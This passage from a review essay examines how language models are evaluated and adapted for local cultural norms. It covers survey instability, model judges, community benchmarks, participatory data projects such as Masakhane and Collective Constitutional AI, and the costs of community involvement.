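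Less direct questions did not solve the problem. When the models compared job application letters written in culturally different tones, their preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions if they had to explain their reasoning first, including short-term versus long-term orientation.

The second assumption was that a few topics are enough to predict the rest. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, whether the answers came from people or from models playing each country. A model that gives Romanian answers about religion may therefore not give Romanian answers about work or family.

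Finally, they tested whether instructions could make a model answer like people from a given country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. An automatically optimised prompt with examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because each country's figures are averages over many people, which lie closer together than individual answers would. Even so, another country's survey answers would have been a better guess than the model's.

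Khan and colleagues also show that forcing a model to choose can create an apparent value. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two countries, it again ranked some above others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Preference pairs also usually force a choice, so a label from someone with no preference looks the same as one from someone who cares a great deal.

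Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability more systematically. They asked twelve models ten questions from the World Values Survey and related surveys, with 30 versions of the instructions that differed in tone and wording, and also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

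$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers across seeds plus the standard deviation across instructions. Its denominator is the standard deviation between different models' average answers. If these three standard deviations are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, the ratio is 1.25, and a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the others.

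The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Adding the two sources of noise is a cautious choice. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.93 in the example, so fewer cases would exceed 1. The ratio is also high for any question on which the models agree, even if each answers fairly consistently. But the noise is clearly too large to ignore. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its initial answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

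Researchers often place models alongside countries on a "cultural map" with two scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on this map, comparable to the distance between some countries. All ten models that the researchers could place were in the self-expressive half, which still supports the broad finding of a Western lean. They could not place Llama 3.1, which refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion, or AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, which refused to answer about national pride. These questions are among those that best separate cultures.

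Nguyen and Ahmad stress that a low ratio establishes only reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree. A model could answer every question consistently even if its answers were unrelated to how it treats a mourner. They also asked all their questions in English. A survey given before and after few-sample adaptation could at best reveal a large shift in the model's opinions, and only if the researcher repeated it with many wordings. It would not show whether the model had learned about the flowers.

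### When to trust a model as judge

Studies disagree about how closely model judges match native speakers. In CARE, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with native annotators' scores. In *Qomhrá* (2025), a paper about a bilingual Irish–English model, Irish speakers and model judges ranked the same models differently.

One reason may be the language. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) tests grammar with pairs of Irish sentences, only one of which is correct. Three native speakers averaged 90% correct, and leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lower. A judge that can't always recognise correct Irish will struggle to grade an Irish condolence letter.

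Another reason is that the judge in *CARE* had a reference answer written by a person. If the reference states that Romanians bring an even number of flowers to a funeral, the judge only has to check whether the response agrees. Without the reference, the judge needs its own knowledge of the custom, and a judge from the same family as the tested model is likely to have the same gaps. In *CRISP*, GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the written norm, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 and 0.70). The annotators had the written norm too, so this shows that a model can apply a rule as people do, but it doesn't test whether the rule is right.

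Judges without a reference can also be unstable across languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) gave four model judges pairs of responses in which one was objectively better, in English, in Chinese, and with the languages switched. Changing the language reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini chose correctly 78.8% of the time in English and 72.8% in Chinese. Reversals in opposite directions partly cancel out in a win rate, but they may not cancel completely. This matters because the advantage of meta-learning in Romanian was only about five points.

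It is less clear whether judges favour an answer simply because it is in English. When two answers were translations of each other, the judges in that study tended to call a tie, and otherwise picked the Chinese answer more often than the English one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges leaned towards English answers when the question was in English, and that some nearly always preferred them even when the question was in another language. A developer therefore has to test each judge in the language it will be used for.

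High agreement with native speakers is not enough to show that a judge detects cultural fit either, because most of the agreement may be about general quality. Suppose that a judge and native speakers compare 100 pairs of answers, and that a local custom decides 10 of them. If the judge agrees with the speakers on 95% of the ordinary pairs but only 20% of the pairs decided by the custom, overall agreement is still about 88%. Validating a judge for local differences therefore requires measuring agreement separately on the pairs that those differences decide.

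A model judge is reasonably trustworthy if it reads the language well and has a reference from community members that covers the decisive point. Without a reference, its verdicts are informative about clarity and completeness, and perhaps about customs that many texts describe, but they are nearly useless for unwritten local norms, even when worded confidently. A reference with a single answer is also unreliable where the community is divided, as Orthodox and Baptist Romanians are about prayers for the dead.

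### Tests at the level of a community

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, replace nations with much smaller groups. They use 6,919 forums on Reddit, where members' votes show which comments each forum likes, and set four tasks for 17 models. With a profile of the forum, which GPT-4o summarised from popular posts, a model has to:

- pick the comment that the forum liked most;
- predict how support was divided among the comments;
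- write a reply that fits the forum;
- work out from the comments and the votes which forum they came from.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the favourite comment from an average of four 40% of the time. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but GPT-4o and Grok-4 were below 40%. Predicting how support was divided among the comments was even harder. No model scored above 0.17 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

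Recognising the forum seemed much easier, with GPT-4o getting 84% right. When Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. The models had evidently recognised the forums mostly from their topics and vocabulary, not from their members' preferences. A model adapted to Romanian could pass a similar test by mentioning Orthodox priests and *colivă*, the sweet wheat dish at Romanian memorial meals, even if it gave advice that Romanians would not follow.

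Accuracy was lower for forums with few subscribers. Models did better with raw conversations from a forum than with a summary of them. This is encouraging for small communities that have records of their own discussions, if the members agree to let those records be used.

Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of norms because people vote for jokes and early comments get more attention. Reddit also publishes only the difference between a comment's upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the totals. It is hard to know how bad 40% is without asking members to do the same task, since they might not reach 60% themselves. The test also gives equal weight to comments that members of any forum would like and comments that only members of this one would, so a model could improve its score by learning what Reddit users like in general.

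### Questions written by local experts

Some newer tests have people from the culture write both the questions and the grading criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes one for Indian languages. Experts in each subject wrote an ideal answer and a list of grading criteria for each question, and other experts reviewed them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*, the test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages and 10 subject areas.

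OpenAI reports that its models have improved a lot on these questions but still have "substantial room for improvement". It compared GPT-5 with rival models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The design gives the grader the local reference it would otherwise lack. But experts on literature or food know things that most people in their culture don't, a limitation that also applies to CARE's questions about cultural entities.

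More recent results come from a ranking of models on several aspects of Irish, published by Údarás na Gaeltachta, the public agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts. The agency's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Gemini 3 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and that the two together represent the state of the art in Irish. Scaling up a model to improve its English does not reliably improve its Irish, so speakers of a small language can't choose a model by its general reputation. However, the ranking measures competence in the language, which is necessary but not sufficient for cultural fit.

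### Thick evaluation

In all the tests so far, someone sets the standard before the model answers. In 2025, Qadri and colleagues argued for "thick" evaluation of AI-generated images, a term taken from the anthropological idea of thick description. In this approach, members of a community interpret the output in their own terms and help decide what counts as success.

A thin evaluation of a condolence letter would check that the letter is polite and grammatical and mentions the right custom. In a thick evaluation, a widow and her neighbours might read the letter together and say that it is correct but sounds as if a priest wrote it, that a friend would have used the dead man's nickname, or that nobody under fifty writes letters any more. A developer would not have known to put these faults on a checklist.

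*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) shows how limited a cultural test can be. Its English dataset of 1,500 items started from an existing collection of prompts. One language model sorted the prompts into UNESCO's categories of culture, another wrote extra prompts for neglected categories, and a third wrote the answers. A model then accepted or rejected the answers based on whether they were helpful, harmless and honest. More than half of the items fall into two categories, which cover festivals and markets.

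One of their example questions is whether people should serve alcohol at every family gathering. The culturally grounded answer is that practices vary and hosts should consider everyone's preferences. This is better than telling everyone to serve alcohol or telling everyone not to, and the test can detect that difference. But an Orthodox family and a Baptist family would get the same advice, and neither would learn what their guests expect.

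One objection to thick evaluation is that it takes a lot of time. Three people supplied 3,060 judgments for the Irish grammar test, but each was a quick choice between two sentences. A group that discusses every answer for five minutes would need more than eight hours for 100 answers. The results are also hard to compare. One group may care most about religion and another about tone, and even two groups from the same village may disagree. Researchers therefore can't use discussions to rank twenty training methods across thirty languages.

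This objection is strong for research on methods but weaker for a particular community, which mainly needs to know whether the new version of a model serves it better than the old one. A community can also combine the two approaches. Its members could discuss a few dozen answers in depth and turn what they find into criteria, which a model judge then applies to thousands of others. The criteria would cover only the faults the members had noticed, so the members would need to repeat the discussion from time to time.

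### Reporting local differences separately

However a developer collects the judgments, an average can hide failure on local differences, as Oh and colleagues' results showed. It can also hide improvement. If 5% of comparisons are local differences, raising accuracy on them from 20% to 80% adds only three points to the average. The margin of error for a win rate from 1,000 prompts is also about three points, so the usual test might not detect that a model had gone from failing on most local customs to following most of them.

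The remedy is to build a separate test set of comparisons where local preferences differ, and to report accuracy on it alongside accuracy on the other comparisons. Both figures are needed because Oh and colleagues' filtered model did well on disagreements only by doing worse than chance on everything else.

To find real local differences, a developer could ask ten community members and ten people from the source population to judge the same pair of responses, and keep the pair if at least eight in each group agree and the two groups prefer opposite responses. If both groups were evenly split, a pair would pass by chance only about 0.6% of the time. If 90% of community members favour the local response, at least eight of the ten would choose it 93% of the time, but if 70% favour it, this falls to 38%. The rule therefore suits firm customs, such as the number of flowers, better than slight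 preferences in tone.

A hundred such pairs would give a margin of error of up to ten points and take at least 2,000 individual judgments. Testing for local fit may therefore take far more local work than producing the hundred labels used for training, which is perhaps why researchers rarely do it.

The two responses in each pair should be equally fluent and differ only in the detail that decides which is better, as in the altered responses of CARB and the polite violations of CRISP. Otherwise a model could choose correctly because of fluency or another irrelevant difference. Testing the same model before local tuning would also help, as would repeating Dao-Sy and colleagues' wrong-country check by tuning the model on another community's pairs.

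A reward model's choices between prepared responses don't show what the language model will write. To test that, members should ask the adapted and original models questions in their own language and compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The developer should report the results separately for Orthodox and Baptist members, along with how often one member's choice matches the majority of the others. If members match the majority 75% of the time, a model that matches it 72% of the time has little left to learn from majority labels, while one that matches it 95% of the time probably reflects more agreement than exists in the community.

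## What local and participatory data collection has added

Judging the finished model is only one of the points at which members of a community can take part in adapting it. In the funeral example there are at least six:

1. Choosing the questions: a Romanian suggests asking what to bring to a funeral, or to the memorial meal forty days later.
2. Writing candidate responses: she writes the answer with six roses that no model offered.
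3. Labelling: she marks which of two answers she prefers.
4. Giving reasons: she explains that even numbers are for the dead, so the developer knows she didn't choose the answer for its length.
5. Testing the result: she asks the adapted model her own questions.
6. Deciding on use: she and her neighbours have a say in whether the developer releases the model and who else may use the data.

A set of 100 labels from community members records only which of the responses they were shown they prefer. The 100 Romanian pairs that Lin and colleagues used didn't record even that, because ChatGPT ranked the responses. Data collection becomes participatory when members also help decide which prompts developers use, which responses they offer, or what they test.

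### Naming what matters

Asking raters which answer is more helpful assumes that helpfulness is what matters. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) instead let people name the dimensions for judging answers. They recruited 11 American students at MIT and 15 working professionals in India to try out a history assistant for secondary-school students.

Participants first practised on examples from an unrelated subject, so that the examples would not suggest any answers. They then talked to the assistant about whatever history interested them. For instance, the MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, and the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Afterwards they attached their own labels to the assistant's answers, sorted the labels into clusters, and met to agree on a list.

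All the MIT students labelled an answer about Thanksgiving, and their labels included "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". A preference pair would have recorded none of these. Pooling the two groups' labels would also have lost a difference in what they meant by "bias". The Indian participants mostly meant religious or colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race, slavery and Native Americans.

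The MIT group ended with six dimensions and the Indian group with eleven. Both wanted empathy and an adjustable level of difficulty. Only the Indian group wanted to be able to switch between schools of historical interpretation and wanted the assistant to challenge false premises in questions.

Nationality may not explain these differences. Six MIT students attended the final discussion in person, while twelve Indian participants met online and lost time to technical problems. Soni and colleagues point out that neither group was representative. They also trained no model, so they measured no outcome beyond the two lists. Open-ended work needs preparation. Early participants produced labels such as "introduction" and "summary", and labels about values became common only after the researchers improved the participants' training.

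### Rules from discussion

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) sought rules for chatbots from groups that developers rarely consult. They held eight video discussions with 44 people in the United States, in separate sessions for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

The participants did not choose most of the material. Experts on hate speech listed themes, a language model generated dialogues about them, and the researchers picked six to ten ambiguous ones for each session. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them for 90 minutes, and rated them again in private. In the first session with each group, the researchers also asked which themes were missing, and they added these to the second.

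In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge this and referred the user to someone who could. The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful.

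They then compared these rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. About 21% of the community rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules against harmful content made up 11% of the community set and between 30% and 73% of the developers' sets. The community rules also put more weight on admitting uncertainty. None of them mentioned human rights, though several of Claude's rules did.

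Part of the contrast probably comes from the study's design, because the researchers left out the most toxic dialogues to protect participants, who then had less reason to ask for rules against toxicity. Bergman and colleagues describe the process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, since participants didn't have to reach agreement, talk to the model or write the rules. They also didn't train a model on the rules, so they leave open whether such rules would reduce harm better than a developer's own.

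### A model trained on the public's principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model using Constitutional AI. In this Anthropic method, a model compares responses using a written list of principles, which replaces some of the human labels. For this experiment, the list came from 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people with no knowledge of generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

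Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas that new principles could not implement, such as having the AI report crimes.

To choose among them, the researchers wanted statements that different camps would support. An algorithm divided the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement $s$ then got a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of agreement in the groups $g$:

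$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

Suppose one group has two thirds of the participants and the other has the rest. A statement with 95% support in the large group and 40% in the small one has 77% support overall, but scores only 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have been kept.

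About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

The public's model showed less social bias than the model with Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two models were practically equal in general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

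On a survey of political opinions, the answers from the public's model were two to three points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, what people want from a model can differ from what they believe, and a test that scores models on how closely they match people's opinions would have given this one a lower score.

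The experiment isolates the effect of the constitution, but not of participation. A small team that happened to write the same principles would have got the same model. The public contributed principles that the developer hadn't thought of or had given less weight. The experiment also didn't directly test whether the model obeyed these principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) notes for constitution-trained models in general. The people who rated the finished models came from a commercial rating platform, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original participants would have recognised their own wishes in the result.

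*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support partly answers this objection, but it protects only groups that the algorithm finds. If 2% of the participants were Baptists and their votes on other matters resembled everyone else's, the algorithm would put them in a larger group. Even if they all rejected a statement, its score would fall by only a few hundredths.

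### Languages whose speakers run the project

Masakhane, an online community for African languages, began with machine translation. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that it grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year. It had no entry requirements. Members voted on meeting agendas, learned to train models on free computing services, and moved between roles. Someone who joined to get teaching material translated, for example, might later build the translation model.

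Thirty-three participants chose the languages that mattered to them and produced 46 translation benchmarks, mostly from English into 39 African languages. Some also created new data. Nigerian participants translated their own stories and theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

Most of the models had learned from religious texts, and they got respectable automatic scores on held-out texts of the same kind. Eleven volunteers who spoke the languages then corrected 707 translations in ten days, often with help from family and friends. The table shows the clearest measured result, comparing the automatic scores with scores for a Covid-19 survey. The survey scores measure how closely each model's output matched the volunteers' corrected version. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 100.

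| Language | Religious texts, automatic | Covid-19 survey, against speakers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

Igbo and Yoruba had similar amounts of training data and similar automatic scores, yet speakers had to rewrite much of the Igbo output and hardly any of the Yoruba. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed while the evaluator had to settle on one. With so few evaluators per language, some of the gap may also reflect how strict each person was. Still, an outsider with only the automatic scores would not have known that dialect was a problem.

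Masakhane publishes its data and models for anyone to use, but Māori speakers in New Zealand refused to give companies the recordings they had made of their language. They had recorded and annotated 300 hours over ten days in 2018, in a project of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media described in *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). They argued that sharing the recordings would let people with no connection to the language shape its future, and that any technology built from the recordings should directly benefit Māori.

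Te Hiku Media has used its data to build speech recognition and pronunciation tools, and has worked with other Indigenous groups on theirs, according to *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024). Outside researchers can take part on the community's terms. For *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022), researchers consulted Te Hiku Media, sought feedback from Māori at every step, and put their data under the Kaitiakitanga licence, which treats researchers as guardians of the data rather than owners.

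These accounts are evidence about control more than quality, since they don't compare the tools with ones that outsiders built. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) describes a continuing tension for Indigenous communities between keeping authority over their language data and using technology that could help revive the language. A community that withholds its data may wait longer for a good chatbot, but it can't take the data back after publishing it.

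### Health questions in three Indian languages

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) gave local people in India a role in choosing the questions and testing the answers. They first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what a good answer needs, and the researchers turned this into instructions for 15 paid workers. The workers wrote health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam from their own experience, then rated three models' answers.

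The project changed the test but left the models as they were. Its main finding about method was that model judges gave very stable scores within a narrow range, while the workers' scores varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and small factual differences. Some of that variation may be noise, but a developer who used only the model judges would have seen smaller differences between answers than the workers did.

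*UPDESH* (2025) repeated the collection process on a larger scale. It collected 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages on health, education, finance and law, and used them for 91,982 pairwise comparisons between model versions. Local questions can therefore become part of routine model development.

There is less evidence that community involvement improves a trained model. Tangarajan and Sharma report marked improvements in cultural fidelity and perceived helpfulness for several Indian languages after native speakers, teachers and linguists checked translations, wrote prompts and corrected biases. But the framework also changed the reward models and mixed in English data, so it's unclear how much the speakers contributed to the improvement.

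### Does participation make a model legitimate?

All of these projects treat participants as a source of information. Many supporters also think that participation gives developers the right to build one set of norms into a system that many people use. Steingrüber and Baum examine this claim, and begin by separating the question of which norms a model should follow from the question of how to train them into it. RLHF and Constitutional AI address only the second question. Either a panel of experts or a village could write the constitution or choose the labels. Collecting labels from members of a community therefore doesn't make the process democratic if a company has chosen the questions and how to combine the answers.

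Some arguments for democratic alignment are that it gives better results, because people may know what is good for them better than experts do, or because a large group may be more reliable than a small one. Condorcet's jury theorem supports the second reason. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires a correct answer to exist. These conditions are plausible for the number of flowers at a funeral, since members know the custom and the correct answer is whatever the community does, but much less plausible for whether a daughter should obey her parents.

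The other kind of argument doesn't depend on results, and responds to the earlier worry about imposed norms. No developer can simply prove that its own norms are correct, but giving everyone affected a say might justify building some of them into a model. Steingrüber and Baum list what supporters of this argument still have to show:

- The model's norms must really coerce users, which they don't if another model is easily available.
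- The coercion must be unjustified.
- Participation must be able to justify it.
- Experts must have no other way to prevent or justify it.

The third condition is particularly hard to meet. Any procedure has rules about who votes and how, and someone could reasonably reject those rules. The principles everyone can accept may also be too general to guide a model, and whoever fills in the details may again be imposing norms on others.

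They conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and that some uses call for a mixture of both, with safeguards against a single dominant AI. Bergman and colleagues reached a similar position from practice. Experts who reviewed the community's rules against legal and human rights standards found some conflicts, and the researchers concluded that it might sometimes be necessary to correct the rules by deferring to experts.

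Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that communities should define what counts as good for them. They reject adding up benefits, because maximising a total favours the majority, and would instead ask whether a project gives every member more real freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. By that standard, a model that helps the young woman in the earlier example stay at university could be good for the community even if most members voted against the advice.

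### Who takes part, and who gains

Participants are rarely typical of their communities. Fourteen of the 15 paid workers in the Indian project had studied at university, all were between 19 and 36, and all used chatbots regularly. Birhane and colleagues observe that projects tend to leave out the worst-off people, including those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people.

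How much a narrow sample matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. One florist can reveal that a custom exists, whatever her education. A developer needs a sample that resembles the community to say how common a view is, and more than a sample to say that the community has agreed to something. Hamna and colleagues partly make up for their narrow group of workers by consulting organisations that serve poor and rural people, though those organisations speak on these people's behalf.

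A related danger is that local elites may speak for everyone else. Birhane and colleagues recall that the British Empire governed through local chiefs and presented this as participation, and they warn that the word "community" can hide power differences within a group. If a developer asks a village for its representatives, it may get elites such as the mayor and the priest. Organisers can reduce the problem with separate sessions and private votes, but such measures don't help people who were never invited. Bergman and colleagues kept participants anonymous to the researchers and collected private ratings after each discussion. Soni and colleagues suggest small sessions for people whom a larger group might silence.

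Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people produce data or labels, often without knowing it or being paid. In participation as consultation, organisers ask for people's views during a short project and can ignore the answers. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. By this classification, providing 100 paid labels is work and taking part in a focus group is consultation.

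Labels and focus groups still have value. Paying someone a fair wage to label 100 comparisons is not unjust, provided that the developer describes the work honestly and doesn't present it as the community's consent. Sloane and colleagues recommend recognising such work by asking for consent, letting people opt out, and paying them. For consultation, they recommend methods suited to the context and a record of how the process went.

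Paying contributors does not determine who profits from their data later. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies can use Masakhane's open data to improve their own products and become the recognised authorities on African languages, while the speakers gain little. The Kaitiakitanga licence is one response to this problem, but it also requires well-meaning outsiders to get permission.

### A shortage of data or of power?

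Lin and colleagues present meta-learning as a way to address "data imbalance" between languages. Nekoto and colleagues object to treating this imbalance as purely technical. In May 2020, Igbo had 27 million speakers but fewer than 1,500 Wikipedia articles, and Luo had more than 4 million speakers but no articles. Some of the causes are political. Colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing in African languages, and in 2018 only 5 of 2,695 affiliations at the main language-technology conferences were African.

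If exclusion is the cause, a method that needs less data from a community treats only a symptom, and might even make exclusion easier. A company that can adapt a model with 100 labels has less reason to hire speakers of the language, fund their universities or ask whether they want the product. According to Sloane and colleagues, the pressure behind this is commercial, because software is profitable when it spreads to new places at little extra cost, and real participation costs money in each one. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes a demanding form of participation in which communities help decide whether a model should be built at all, which people can't do by choosing between two responses on a form.

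The technical description is still useful because a Luo speaker who needs health advice this year gains from a better model, whatever the history. Few-sample adaptation could also shift power toward local institutions. The final tuning of BLOOM took half an hour on 100 pairs, so a broadcaster, church or university that had a suitable starting model could do it without a large company. But it matters who holds the data and the adapted model, because the same methods make it equally easy for a company to adapt a model without involving local people.

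### What a fixed budget buys

Hamna and colleagues paid people 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each response they evaluated, so 100 local questions cost 1,000 rupees, or about 12 dollars. These rates leave out recruitment, interviews and checking, which probably cost much more.

For a rough comparison, suppose a community project can pay for 100 hours of members' time. The labelling and writing times in the table are assumptions. The workshop follows the format Bergman and colleagues used, with half an hour of preparation and 90 minutes of discussion.

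| Use of 100 hours | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on random prompts | 2 minutes per label | 3,000 labels |
| Locally written pairs | 15 minutes to write a prompt and two responses, plus five labels | 240 pairs with five labels each |
| Deliberative workshops | 2 hours per person | 50 people in about nine discussions |

If 5% of prompts concern mourning, about 150 of 3,000 random labels will too. In the earlier worked example, that would be more than enough to change the model's preference, as long as some of the candidate responses followed the local custom. A custom that comes up in one prompt in 500 would get only about six labels. The 240 written pairs can all concern local customs, and a community member can write a response that follows the custom if no candidate does, but the pairs cover only what the writers thought of.

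Workshops produce very little training data. Bergman and colleagues obtained 38 rules from 88 hours of participants' time. But workshops can bring out reasons, exceptions and disagreements that the other two methods miss. They can also cost more per hour, because discussions need a moderator and participants have to attend at a fixed time. Bergman and colleagues paid $75 an hour, or $6,600 in total. At the $17 an hour that Soni and colleagues paid, the same 88 hours would have cost about $1,500.

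A sensible project would probably combine discussion, preference labelling and testing. Ten people could spend 20 hours discussing which customs outsiders get wrong and where members disagree. They could then spend 50 hours writing 120 pairs and giving each five labels, and the remaining 30 hours making 900 blind comparisons between the adapted and original models. This plan spends more time on discussion and testing than usual, but still produces more than the hundred pairs that few-sample methods need.

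Giving members a say over the model's release and the reuse of their data takes few paid hours. The developer mainly has to agree beforehand that members can refuse, as the Māori speakers did.
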